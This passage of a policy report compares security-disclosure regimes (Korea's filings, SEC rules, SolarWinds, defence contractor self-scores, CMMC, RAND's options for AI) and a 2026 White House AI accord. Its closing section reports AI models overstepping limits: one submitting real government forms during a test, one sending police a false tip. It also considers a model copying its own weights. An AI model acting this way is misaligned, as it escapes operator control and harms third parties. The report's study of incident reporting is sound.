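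That rate probably doesn't apply to all 666 companies that had to file in 2025. The ministry chose 26 services with at least a million daily users and 14 telecoms operators, including the three largest. Their complicated IT budgets could raise the error rate, though their large accounting departments could lower it. The percentage also doesn't show the size or direction of the errors. Even so, if half of a sample of the biggest services had to correct their figures, a ranking of Korean companies by security spending may be unreliable.

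The penalties do little to encourage accuracy. A company faces a fine of up to 10 million won if it obstructs the check or ignores a request for correction. A company that overstates its spending but corrects the figure when asked appears to avoid this fine. The maximum fine would be less than 0.1% of Lotte Card's annual security spending.

Companies can also have a firm examine their figures before they file. In March 2024 the ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency announced a guide for these firms, partly because they can reach different judgements, according to DataGuidance's *South Korea* (2024). Both this examination and the ministry's check deal mainly with the accounts, which can show that Lotte Card spent 12.57 billion won on security but not whether the spending made the company harder to hack.

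### The extension in 2027 and the AI developers it reaches

On 20 October 2026, the Korean cabinet approved a decree that removes the sales threshold from 1 January 2027. *정보보호 공시 의무, 내년 전체 상장사(2648곳)로 확대* (방, 2026) reports that the disclosure duty will then extend to all 2,648 companies on Korea's two main stock markets, apart from shell companies set up to buy other businesses. The decree also ends exemptions for financial companies and public bodies. Small firms have until 2029 to comply.

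The ministry will need a much larger team of checkers. Checking 40 filings covered 6% of the 666 due in 2025, but would cover only 1.5% of 2,648. In November the government announced briefings in five regions for companies that have never filed, according to Edaily's *내년 정보보호 공시 의무 확대…정부, 전국 5곳서 설명회* (2026). These companies will presumably make at least as many mistakes as large telecoms companies that have filed for several years.

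No part of the scheme names AI developers, so coverage depends on what else a company is:

| Kind of AI developer | In 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, with sales of at least 300 billion won, such as Naver | Covered | Covered |
| Listed, with lower sales | Only if another test applies | Covered, or from 2029 if small |
| Unlisted, with a million daily users | Covered | Covered |
| Unlisted, with fewer users | Only if it runs a network, data centre or cloud service | Also covered if it must hold a security certificate |

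The last row matters most for start-ups. According to Samil PwC, the new group of certificate holders includes companies with at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in revenue from online services. A laboratory that trains a powerful model but sells little would still be exempt, much as under California's revenue threshold.

Naver, which scored zero for security measures in the study by Stelling and colleagues, has to include security spending and staff figures in its Korean filing. Those figures cover the whole company, including its search engine and online shops, so they don't show what share goes to protecting its AI models.

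### A government assessment of security levels

A separate amendment to the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services, lets the ministry judge companies' security itself. A parliamentary committee passed it in December 2025. According to Shin & Kim's *정보통신망법 및 개인정보 보호법 개정안의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2026), the amendment requires the ministry to assess each year how stable a company's networks are and how reliable its information is. The assessment covers companies above thresholds set by decree for type of business, revenue and number of users. The ministry may publish the results and recommend improvements.

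Shin & Kim expect the assessments to turn security into an indicator that lets people compare companies. That would improve on spending figures, because an assessor can look at what the money achieved. How useful the results are will depend on choices the bill left open, such as whether assessors test defences or only read documents, and whether they publish one overall grade or several. Publication is also optional, so if the ministry published only good results, customers would have to guess the rest.

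The amendment has much larger penalties than the disclosure scheme. In the committee's version, a company that suffers two breaches within five years through intent or gross negligence can be fined up to 3% of its annual revenue. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum would be 30 billion won, 3,000 times the maximum fine for not filing. The amended law took effect in October 2026, according to Edaily's *반복 해킹에 과징금…CISO 임원 지정·이용자 통지 의무화* (2026), although the committee's version delayed some provisions until a year after the law was published.

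안 (2026), in *침해사고로 2시간 넘게 서비스 멈추면 이용자 통지해야⋯과기부 입법예고*, reports that a draft decree from July would require companies to tell users when a breach disrupts a service for two hours or more. The decree would also give a company's head of security explicit authority to inspect the security of contractors, but spending figures don't show whether anyone carries out such inspections.

### What the AI Basic Act asks operators to document

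South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Article 34 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring, lending and transport. Companies that provide such systems must have:

- a plan for managing risks
- a way of explaining the system's results, as far as technically possible, and an outline of its training data
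- a plan for protecting users
- human oversight
- documents that show what they have done about safety and reliability

The ministry's guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists what the company must post publicly: the main points of its risk management, its approach to explanations, its measures for protecting users, and the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system. The company may leave out trade secrets, and it must keep the supporting documents for five years.

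Security is a small part of this list. The guideline, which is not legally binding, includes questions about defences against attacks on data and models under user protection. It also suggests that companies using openly available models check for known weaknesses and follow security updates. None of the published items requires a company to describe who can copy its model weights. The guideline advises companies worried about trade secrets to publish mainly their management structure and users' rights, rather than technical specifications.

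Publishing a supervisor's name and contact details could help an attacker by providing an obvious target for a fake email or a bribe, particularly if that person also has wide access to the system. A company could reduce the risk by giving supervisors no access to model weights and publishing a shared address, if the ministry accepts one.

The duties also depend more on how a model is used than on how powerful it is. If a recruitment firm builds a general-purpose model into a hiring tool, the firm counts as the developer of the high-impact system under the guideline. The company that trained the underlying model, and holds the weights an attacker would want to steal, may have no duties under Article 34 for that tool. The recruitment firm can ask that company for the documents it needs, and the company must make an effort to cooperate. Article 32 separately requires developers of the largest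 models to report the results of their safety work to the ministry.

### The American narrative

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, adopted its cybersecurity rules in July 2023. Because the rules are for investors, the test throughout is whether something is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

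Each year a company must describe its process, if it has one, for identifying and managing material cyber risks. It must also state whether it uses outside assessors, whether it has a process for risks from suppliers, how its board oversees these risks and what relevant expertise its managers have. It does not have to give a budget, a headcount or a test result.

A company must also report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than of discovering it. Suppose a developer finds on Monday 2 March that someone has copied a model, and concludes on Monday 16 March that the theft is material. Its report is due on Friday 20 March, 18 days after the discovery. The company may not delay the decision unreasonably. The US Attorney General can postpone the report to protect national security or public safety.

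| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Spending, staff, certificates and activities | A description of processes and oversight |
| Intended readers | The public | Investors |
| Regular deadline | 30 June | With the annual report |
| Routine check | Ministry reviews a sample | SEC staff review filings and can ask questions |
| If it is wrong | Correction, with a small fine for refusing | SEC enforcement or lawsuits by shareholders |

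The SEC's incident rule could fill part of the gap in California's SB 53 for listed AI developers. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if somebody is hurt, but investors would probably want to know about the theft of a company's main product even if nobody was hurt. The SEC's test is financial, however, so a large technology company might reasonably decide that the theft of an older model was immaterial to its profits, even if the thief could use the model to write malware. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all file reports with the SEC, while companies that have not sold securities to the public are generally exempt.

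Companies can easily use standard wording in the annual descriptions. Almost any large company could truthfully write that it follows a recognised framework, has a plan for incidents, hires outside experts and briefs a board committee, whether its security is excellent or poor. The rules require enough detail to inform an investor, but the SEC chose not to require technical detail that could help attackers.

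Generic wording can also hide what a company already knows. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over what they had told investors about past intrusions. One of them, Unisys, agreed to pay $4 million. According to the SEC, the company had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data.

Many early filers used the form for material incidents before they had decided whether the incident was material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to report such cases under a different heading, so that investors could tell which incidents were material. A year later several banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the four-day rule, arguing that early publicity interferes with investigations and gives criminals leverage. They had some evidence about leverage, because in November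 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the attack.

### SolarWinds: a public statement and private assessments

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Russian state hackers secretly added a backdoor to Orion, and the company sent it to as many as 18,000 customers in routine updates. The attack became public in December 2020.

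Since 2017 SolarWinds's website had carried a "Security Statement" aimed largely at customers. It described strong passwords, tight control over staff access and the use of a NIST security framework. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud, alleging that employees had repeatedly contradicted the statement in presentations, emails and assessments.

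One of those assessments closely resembled an indicator scorecard. According to the SEC's complaint, SolarWinds staff compared the company in 2019 with 325 government security controls. They found a programme or practice in place for 21 (6%) and none for 198 (61%). The rest needed further review. SolarWinds replied that the SEC was confusing two NIST documents, because the 325 controls came from a detailed catalogue for government systems, not from the general framework named in the statement. The distinction is fair, but few customers reading the statement would have known about it.

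On 18 July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the passages on access controls and passwords were false. These claims could proceed even though the statement was written for customers, because investors could read it too. He dismissed claims based on blog posts and press releases, which he considered too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. He also rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls.

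The ruling did not establish that SolarWinds had lied, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently, without a trial or a penalty. It said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case. SolarWinds had already agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit over the attack.

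An AI developer faces a similar risk if its own records contradict what it publishes about its security. A precise claim, such as that only people whose roles require it can reach the weights, resembles the passages on which legal claims survived in the SolarWinds case, while "We take security seriously" resembles those on which they did not. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, as SB 53 also does. Defence contractors that send false scores to the US government can also face legal action.

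The case may also discourage honest self-assessment. A security team that records 198 missing controls is doing its job, but its report could later become evidence in court. A company might respond by having lawyers supervise the work or by asking for fewer written scores. It would be better protected if the security team checked every public statement against the latest internal assessment before publication, and again whenever the assessment changes.

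### Does spending or prose predict fewer breaches?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary companies and hospitals, and the evidence on spending is mixed. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that US health care organisations that invested in security before a breach later had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one. Voluntary investment also worked better than investment under outside pressure. This raises a concern about laws that set a minimum, such as the proposed SB 27, because a company that spends only to satisfy a rule may buy whatever is easiest to count.

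Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, also studied US hospitals and found that having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The benefit depended on whether a hospital built the technology into its daily work or adopted it mainly for show, a difference that a spending ratio would not reveal.

The wording of companies' security disclosures has some value in predicting breaches. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, analysed security warnings in US companies' annual reports. Their model matched the wording to later breach announcements about 77% of the time. Companies that wrote about measures to reduce the risk were less likely to announce a breach. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, compared companies'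 warnings with those of recently hacked firms and found that companies with similar wording were more likely to be attacked later.

Both studies of text rely largely on disclosures made before the 2023 rules, when companies had more freedom over what to write and their wording could reveal more about them. Now that every company has to answer the same questions, and lawyers can copy the answers of their peers, the wording may reveal less. It would reveal even less if investors or regulators began to score the text.

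Breach counts are also a poor way to judge either approach. Large, well-known companies attract more attacks and spend more on security, so a simple comparison of spending and breaches could make spending look harmful. Companies often raise their budgets after a breach, which has the same effect.

Korea's filings could support a better test because they give comparable figures for the same companies year after year. Researchers have so far used them for other questions. Baek and Lee examined how the scheme worked up to 2020. *Analysis on ISMS Certification and Organizational Characteristics based on Information Security Disclosure Data* (Kim and Kim, 2023) examined which kinds of organisation obtain security certificates. A study of breaches would need to compare each company's spending in one year with its incidents in later years, allow for its size and use the corrected figures. Extending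 the scheme to all listed companies will make this easier from 2027, but only a few of those companies train large AI models, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about how to protect model weights.

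## How US defence contractors score their own security, and lessons from other regulated sectors

US defence contractors file a score that reflects which security controls they have in place, whereas South Korea's filings show what a company spends on security. A contractor that knowingly files a false score may owe the government three times the government's losses.

The score applies to companies that handle controlled unclassified information for the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. This information is sensitive but not secret, and includes much of the technical data behind military equipment. The companies' contracts require them to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171.

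### A score from 110 to −203

Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses points for every requirement it has not met. The number of points lost depends on how much harm the gap could do.

| Points lost | Requirements | Effect of a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could let attackers exploit the network or remove sensitive data | Scanning for vulnerabilities |
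| 3 or 5 | 2 | Smaller if the contractor has a partial version | Multifactor login |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | Encrypting sensitive data on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Escorting visitors |
| No value | 1 | Nobody can carry out the assessment | A written system security plan |

A contractor with a security plan and nothing else would lose (44 × 5) + (14 × 3) + (51 × 1) = 313 points. Its score would be 110 − 313 = −203, the lowest possible.

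Most contractors fall somewhere in between. Suppose a maker of aircraft parts has five gaps:

| Requirement | Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11.2, scan for vulnerabilities | No scans | 5 |
| 3.5.3, multifactor login | Only for administrators and remote users | 3 |
| 3.1.19, encrypt sensitive data on mobile devices | No encryption | 3 |
| 3.5.5, prevent reuse of user identifiers | Staff reuse old usernames | 1 |
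| 3.10.3, escort visitors | Visitors walk around alone | 1 |

The company loses 13 points and scores 97. It must also have plans of action stating how and when it will close each gap. Without them, it would also fail requirement 3.12.2, lose 3 more points and score 94.

A contractor that has a plan to fix a gap still loses the points for it. If it has rolled out multifactor login to 75% of its users and is still working on the rest, the requirement counts as unmet. But a requirement can count as met despite two kinds of gap, if the contractor documents them properly. One is a temporary fault in a control that already worked, for example when a software patch invalidates the certificate of an encryption tool. The other is a lasting exception, such as a specialised factory machine that cannot run the required software. The method limits temporary faults only to a reasonable time, so a lenient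 self-assessor has some room to classify unfinished work as a temporary fault.

Because the method only adds up lost points, strengths elsewhere can make up for a fundamental weakness. A contractor that fails only the requirement to limit access to authorised users scores 105, while one that fails six one-point requirements scores 104. Yet the Department of Defense warns that failing the access requirement "renders all the other Access Control requirements ineffective".

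The point values would also be a poor fit for an AI developer. Separating duties so that no employee can do harm alone, training staff to spot insider threats, and protecting stored data are worth only one point each. A developer could lack all three and still score 107, even though one dishonest engineer might then be able to steal its most valuable model.

### Who sees the score

The contractor posts its total in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database, along with the date by which it expects to reach 110. The entry does not show which requirements the contractor missed. Defense Department staff and the contractor can see the score, but the public and rival companies cannot.

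The department assigns each score a confidence level. A self-assessment gets "Low" because the contractor produced it. If trained officials review the contractor's security plan, the score gets "Medium". For "High", officials examine evidence such as recent scan results, preferably on site, and may ask to see a control working. The contractor then has 14 business days to dispute the findings. All three kinds of assessment use the same scoring system, so officials can compare a contractor's own score with theirs.

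### How accurate the self-scores are

In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors. According to Mitch and colleagues, the contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor login, managed vulnerabilities poorly or did too little to protect the government's information. These audits came before the 2020 scoring text, so they tested contractors' general assurances of compliance, not their scores.

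More recent evidence suggests that numerical scores have not made self-assessment reliable. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that self-scores had reached an all-time high while contractors doubted their accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported similar findings from two industry surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so they benefit if contractors feel unready. The finding is still believable, because a contractor has little to gain from admitting in a survey that its score may be wrong.

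The clearest case is MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted these facts in a March 2025 settlement.

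A score of 104 means a loss of 6 points, while a score of −142 means a loss of 252, which takes at least 56 failed requirements, more than half the list. Some of those may have been partly complete, since the method gives almost no partial credit, and the two scores are 18 months apart. But MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. Until January 2021, the month it filed its score, it also lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems, which the method requires before a contractor can be scored.

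Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its self-score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. Contractors that score themselves therefore have to keep their scores accurate after filing, even if they believed the scores were correct when they filed them.

### The price of a false score

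The Justice Department brought the case under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for payment from the federal government. A contractor that misstates its security and then invoices the government may be making such a claim. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim.

The government does not have to prove that anyone intended to lie. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel et al., 2026) explains that the False Claims Act also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. What MORSECORP learned from its consultant may have increased its legal risk, but a contractor that avoids outside assessments so as not to learn its real score could still be liable. A senior official must also affirm the company's compliance every year, which makes it harder to blame a junior employee for an outdated score.

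The False Claims Act gives insiders a financial reason to come forward, because a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the MORSECORP whistleblower, puts that share at 15% to 30%. Its client received $851,000, or 18.5%. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies him as Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security. Few outsiders could have known as much about the company's controls. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers from punishment but offers them no such reward.

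Whether this deters cheating depends on the odds of getting caught. Fuentes and colleagues cite government estimates of about $105,000 for an outside assessment and $543,400 for a larger company's first year of work to meet the requirements. MORSECORP paid about seven times that total. On those figures alone, a company would expect to save money by cheating unless it put its chance of a similar settlement above 14%. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's settlement as only the ninth since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021. The two largest were $11 million each. Tens of thousands of contractors handle sensitive information, so the average risk looks far below 14%, though a company whose head of security is unhappy should expect a higher risk.

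### Certification and its suspension

In 2020, the department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to unreliable self-assessment. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a continuously updated online copy of the federal rule, gives a different scoring method for each of CMMC's three levels.

| Level | Information | Who assesses, as designed | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
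| 1 | Basic contract information | The contractor | Pass or fail, with every requirement met |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The contractor or an outside firm, depending on the contract | 110 down to −203 |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The Defense Department | One point per extra requirement, after a perfect Level 2 score |

Level 1 avoids trade-offs entirely because one missing control fails the whole assessment. Level 3 partly avoids them by requiring 110 points before an assessment can begin.

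The department planned to introduce certification in four phases. Phase I began in November 2025 and added self-assessments for Levels 1 and 2 to new contracts. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required an outside assessment for many Level 2 contracts. Phase III was to add government audits at Level 3 in 2027, and Phase IV was to extend coverage to all contractors in 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II of its CMMC programme. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that the decision also halted the two later phases. The programme was therefore still in its first phase in December. Contractors must still score themselves, post the result and affirm it each year. In the meantime, the department says it will rely on these self-assessments and on "select government-led assessments".

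The Defense Department said that CMMC had "created prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, estimates that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, though this is not an estimate of the typical cost (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The Defense Department puts the cost for a small firm at less than half of that, with $105,000 for the assessment and $148,200 for the first year's security work.

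Much of this money would pay for controls that contractors had already promised to have. A company that truthfully scored 110 would need to pay for little beyond the assessment itself. If a contractor must spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on new security work to be certified, its earlier score was probably too high or it had long been working below the standard. The assessment fee is the only cost that certification clearly adds, though it is still heavy for a small workshop with one defence contract.

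The department expected about 80,000 companies to need a Phase II assessment, but in May 2026 there were only around 100 third-party assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the programme needed thousands. If each company needed an assessment every three years, 100 assessors would each have to do about 267 a year, or more than one every working day. In a CyberSheath survey from October 2025, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared. One specialist quoted by Poireault thought this lack of readiness was the likely reason for the suspension.

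SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's review received more than 1,100 responses, and that over half supported the pause. Many came from companies that would have had to pay for assessments, so the count is weak evidence of whether certification improves security. Organisations that earn money from certification have the opposite interest. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, called the programme's private-sector approach "the converse of bureaucracy", though it supported cutting duplicate paperwork and unnecessary cost.

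In the review, the department also asked whether self-assessments improve security in practice, just as it was returning to relying on them. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. In December a Florida assessment firm sued the department, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the outside checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

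Some contractors have continued despite the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, in which most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Contractors have a legal reason to continue. Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension increases a contractor's risk under the False Claims Act, because the contractor loses the independent record that an outside assessment would have provided. Their law firm advises contractors on that risk, but the reasoning is sound, since an executive who signs for a score of 110 is safer with an assessor's report to support it.

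### What RAND learned from other industries

RAND's comparison of US security regimes, by Mitch and colleagues, covers the rules for defence contractors. It combined case studies with a literature review and 17 interviews conducted from January to March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The text mentions seven regimes, but its list of case studies has eight because it adds the federal programme for approving cloud services.

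The study concludes that a regime needs four elements, and that security gaps become more common when one of them is weak.

| Element | What it involves | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | Legal authority, staff and expertise | The cloud programme fell behind, so some federal agencies used services it had not approved |
| Security requirements | Clear standards for what to protect and how | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade |
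| Verification | Audits, reports and tests | Some scanning tools for card-payment companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a licence or contract | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and a 2005 law made penalties possible |

A nuclear operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must report performance indicators and any event that could compromise security. The commission uses these self-reports to direct its inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems, which they can then examine on site.

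The health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. In the law's early years, the health department relied mainly on their self-assessments and seldom audited them unless someone complained or reported a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Between 2010 and 2023, complaints and incidents rose while the department's investigative staff shrank by 30%, at one point to 60 people, or one for more than 16,000 organisations.

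The comparison partly reflects resources, since no agency could inspect a million clinics as closely as a few dozen power stations. Mitch and colleagues also had too little public data on actual security to say which regimes work best. They could show that unchecked organisations often failed to follow the rules, but not how many thefts or attacks the stricter regimes prevented.

### Four options for AI

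From these cases the study develops three compliance regimes for AI developers and a fourth option without one.

| Option | Who runs it | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | An extension of the cloud programme | Medium | Medium | Medium |
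| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards and disputes | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | Low |

Mandatory standards would need an act of Congress. A regulator could then order corrections, impose increasing penalties, publicise failures and suspend a developer's operations. Approval for federal use would need no new law, because the government can set conditions for what it buys. Developers could choose whether to seek this approval, and stricter requirements might drive some away. An industry consortium could use its members' technical knowledge, but would have an incentive to keep its standards lenient so that companies would join.

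Under self-regulation, the government could still share intelligence, help vet staff and lend developers teams to test their security by trying to break in. This would also help under any of the other options.

Mitch and colleagues suggest that the choice of precedent should depend mostly on how dangerous policymakers think advanced AI could become. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, nuclear power is the better precedent. If the likely harm is smaller, an industry scheme may be enough. Their method cannot determine how severe the harm could be, because no earlier security failure at an AI company shows how bad the consequences could get.

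### How well the lessons fit AI developers

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a shortage of assessors would be a much less serious problem than it was for defence contractors under CMMC. A team of 60, the number of HIPAA investigators, could assign six people to each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. It would be harder to find 60 people who understand both AI systems and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and who would accept a government salary.

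The threat of exclusion is also weaker for AI developers because there are few leading ones. The Defense Department can often replace an aircraft parts maker that has a poor score. A government that depends on one of a few leading AI models would find it much harder to stop using it, and the developer would know that.

A second difference is the threat from state attackers. The requirements in NIST SP 800-171 form part of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Even a verified score of 110, the maximum, would therefore not show that a developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service. The mandatory option in the RAND study addresses this by setting goals for protection against states and having government teams test the defences.

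AI companies also change faster than companies in most regulated industries. The Defense Department's method calls for an assessment about every three years. In that time a developer may move its models to new data centres, hire thousands of people and hand much of its programming to AI agents. Kirsten Davies, the official in charge of the CMMC review, has similarly said that the programme should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

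The usual remedy is to set goals and let companies choose their own methods, as the rules for chemical plants did. Such rules go out of date more slowly than lists of controls, but they require skilled officials to decide whether each company's plan is good enough. Mitch and colleagues describe mixed regimes that set exact rules for basic measures, such as access controls, and leave room for judgement on others, such as insider threats. A similar mix would suit AI fairly well, with fixed rules on who can copy model weights and more freedom over defences specific to AI.

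The legal threat behind the defence scores would be the hardest part to copy. The False Claims Act covers defence contractors because they ask the government for money. A developer that published a false account of its security for customers would not usually be making a claim under the act, though it might be if it made the same statement to win a federal contract. The government can also attach conditions when it gives contractors its information to guard, whereas AI developers own their models. Requiring approval for federal use would give the government some of that leverage, but a developer with millions of private customers could turn down government work far more easily than a company that makes missile parts.

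## Outside audits of AI developers and the White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to hire outside auditors, although no federal law required it. They made the promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump published the same day. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the companies in the accord. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

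### Four layers and five dates

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
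4. An independent committee of the board oversees these teams and receives their reports and the auditor's.

The controls should address cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems. The list does not include protecting model weights. An auditor could interpret "cybersecurity" broadly to include a company's own defences, but most of the list is about harm that models might cause. A company could therefore keep its promise even if its auditor never checks who can copy its weights.

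The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The December statement names SpaceX in place of xAI. The table uses the dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the companies have not settled |
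|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its powers, and its independence from the staff it checks |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
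| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether outsiders learn the result |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and it does not have to publish what the auditor finds. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The wording of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing a model from outside, without inspecting the company.

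The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors start a month before the standards are due. They could use that month to help write better standards, but they would then be judging their own advice.

### Incident reports that are "not optional"

The task force took a firmer tone on incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

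After Anthropic reported this, the task force issued a statement on 9 October, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process "is not optional". Curi and colleagues report that these requirements apply to all AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

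The statement has little legal basis. It refers to the accord and to the government's duty to protect its systems, but cites no statute and sets no penalty or deadline in days. Seven weeks later, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test. The six signatories therefore have a political commitment to the White House and other developers have a warning, but neither group has a clear legal duty.

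The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its 120-day deadline for settling how the government should handle AI falls around 12 February 2027.

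A day after the meeting, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train and test AI agents. Hoefer explains that the practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. This definition is much broader than the one in California's SB 53. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites state officials as saying that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet that law's reporting threshold.

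The new definition is less useful for theft. If a hacker steals a model's weights, the model is the target, so the theft is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If a model copied its own weights out of the company, that could be both a cybersecurity incident and an incident under the new definition. The practices for companies also include keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, finding the root cause of each incident and reporting near-misses. An auditor would need many of the same records.

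Prompt reporting also depends on prompt detection. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting rule that counts from discovery would cover only the time between noticing the incident and telling the police, and not the much longer delay before that. The number of days from an incident to its discovery would be a useful indicator for an auditor to check.

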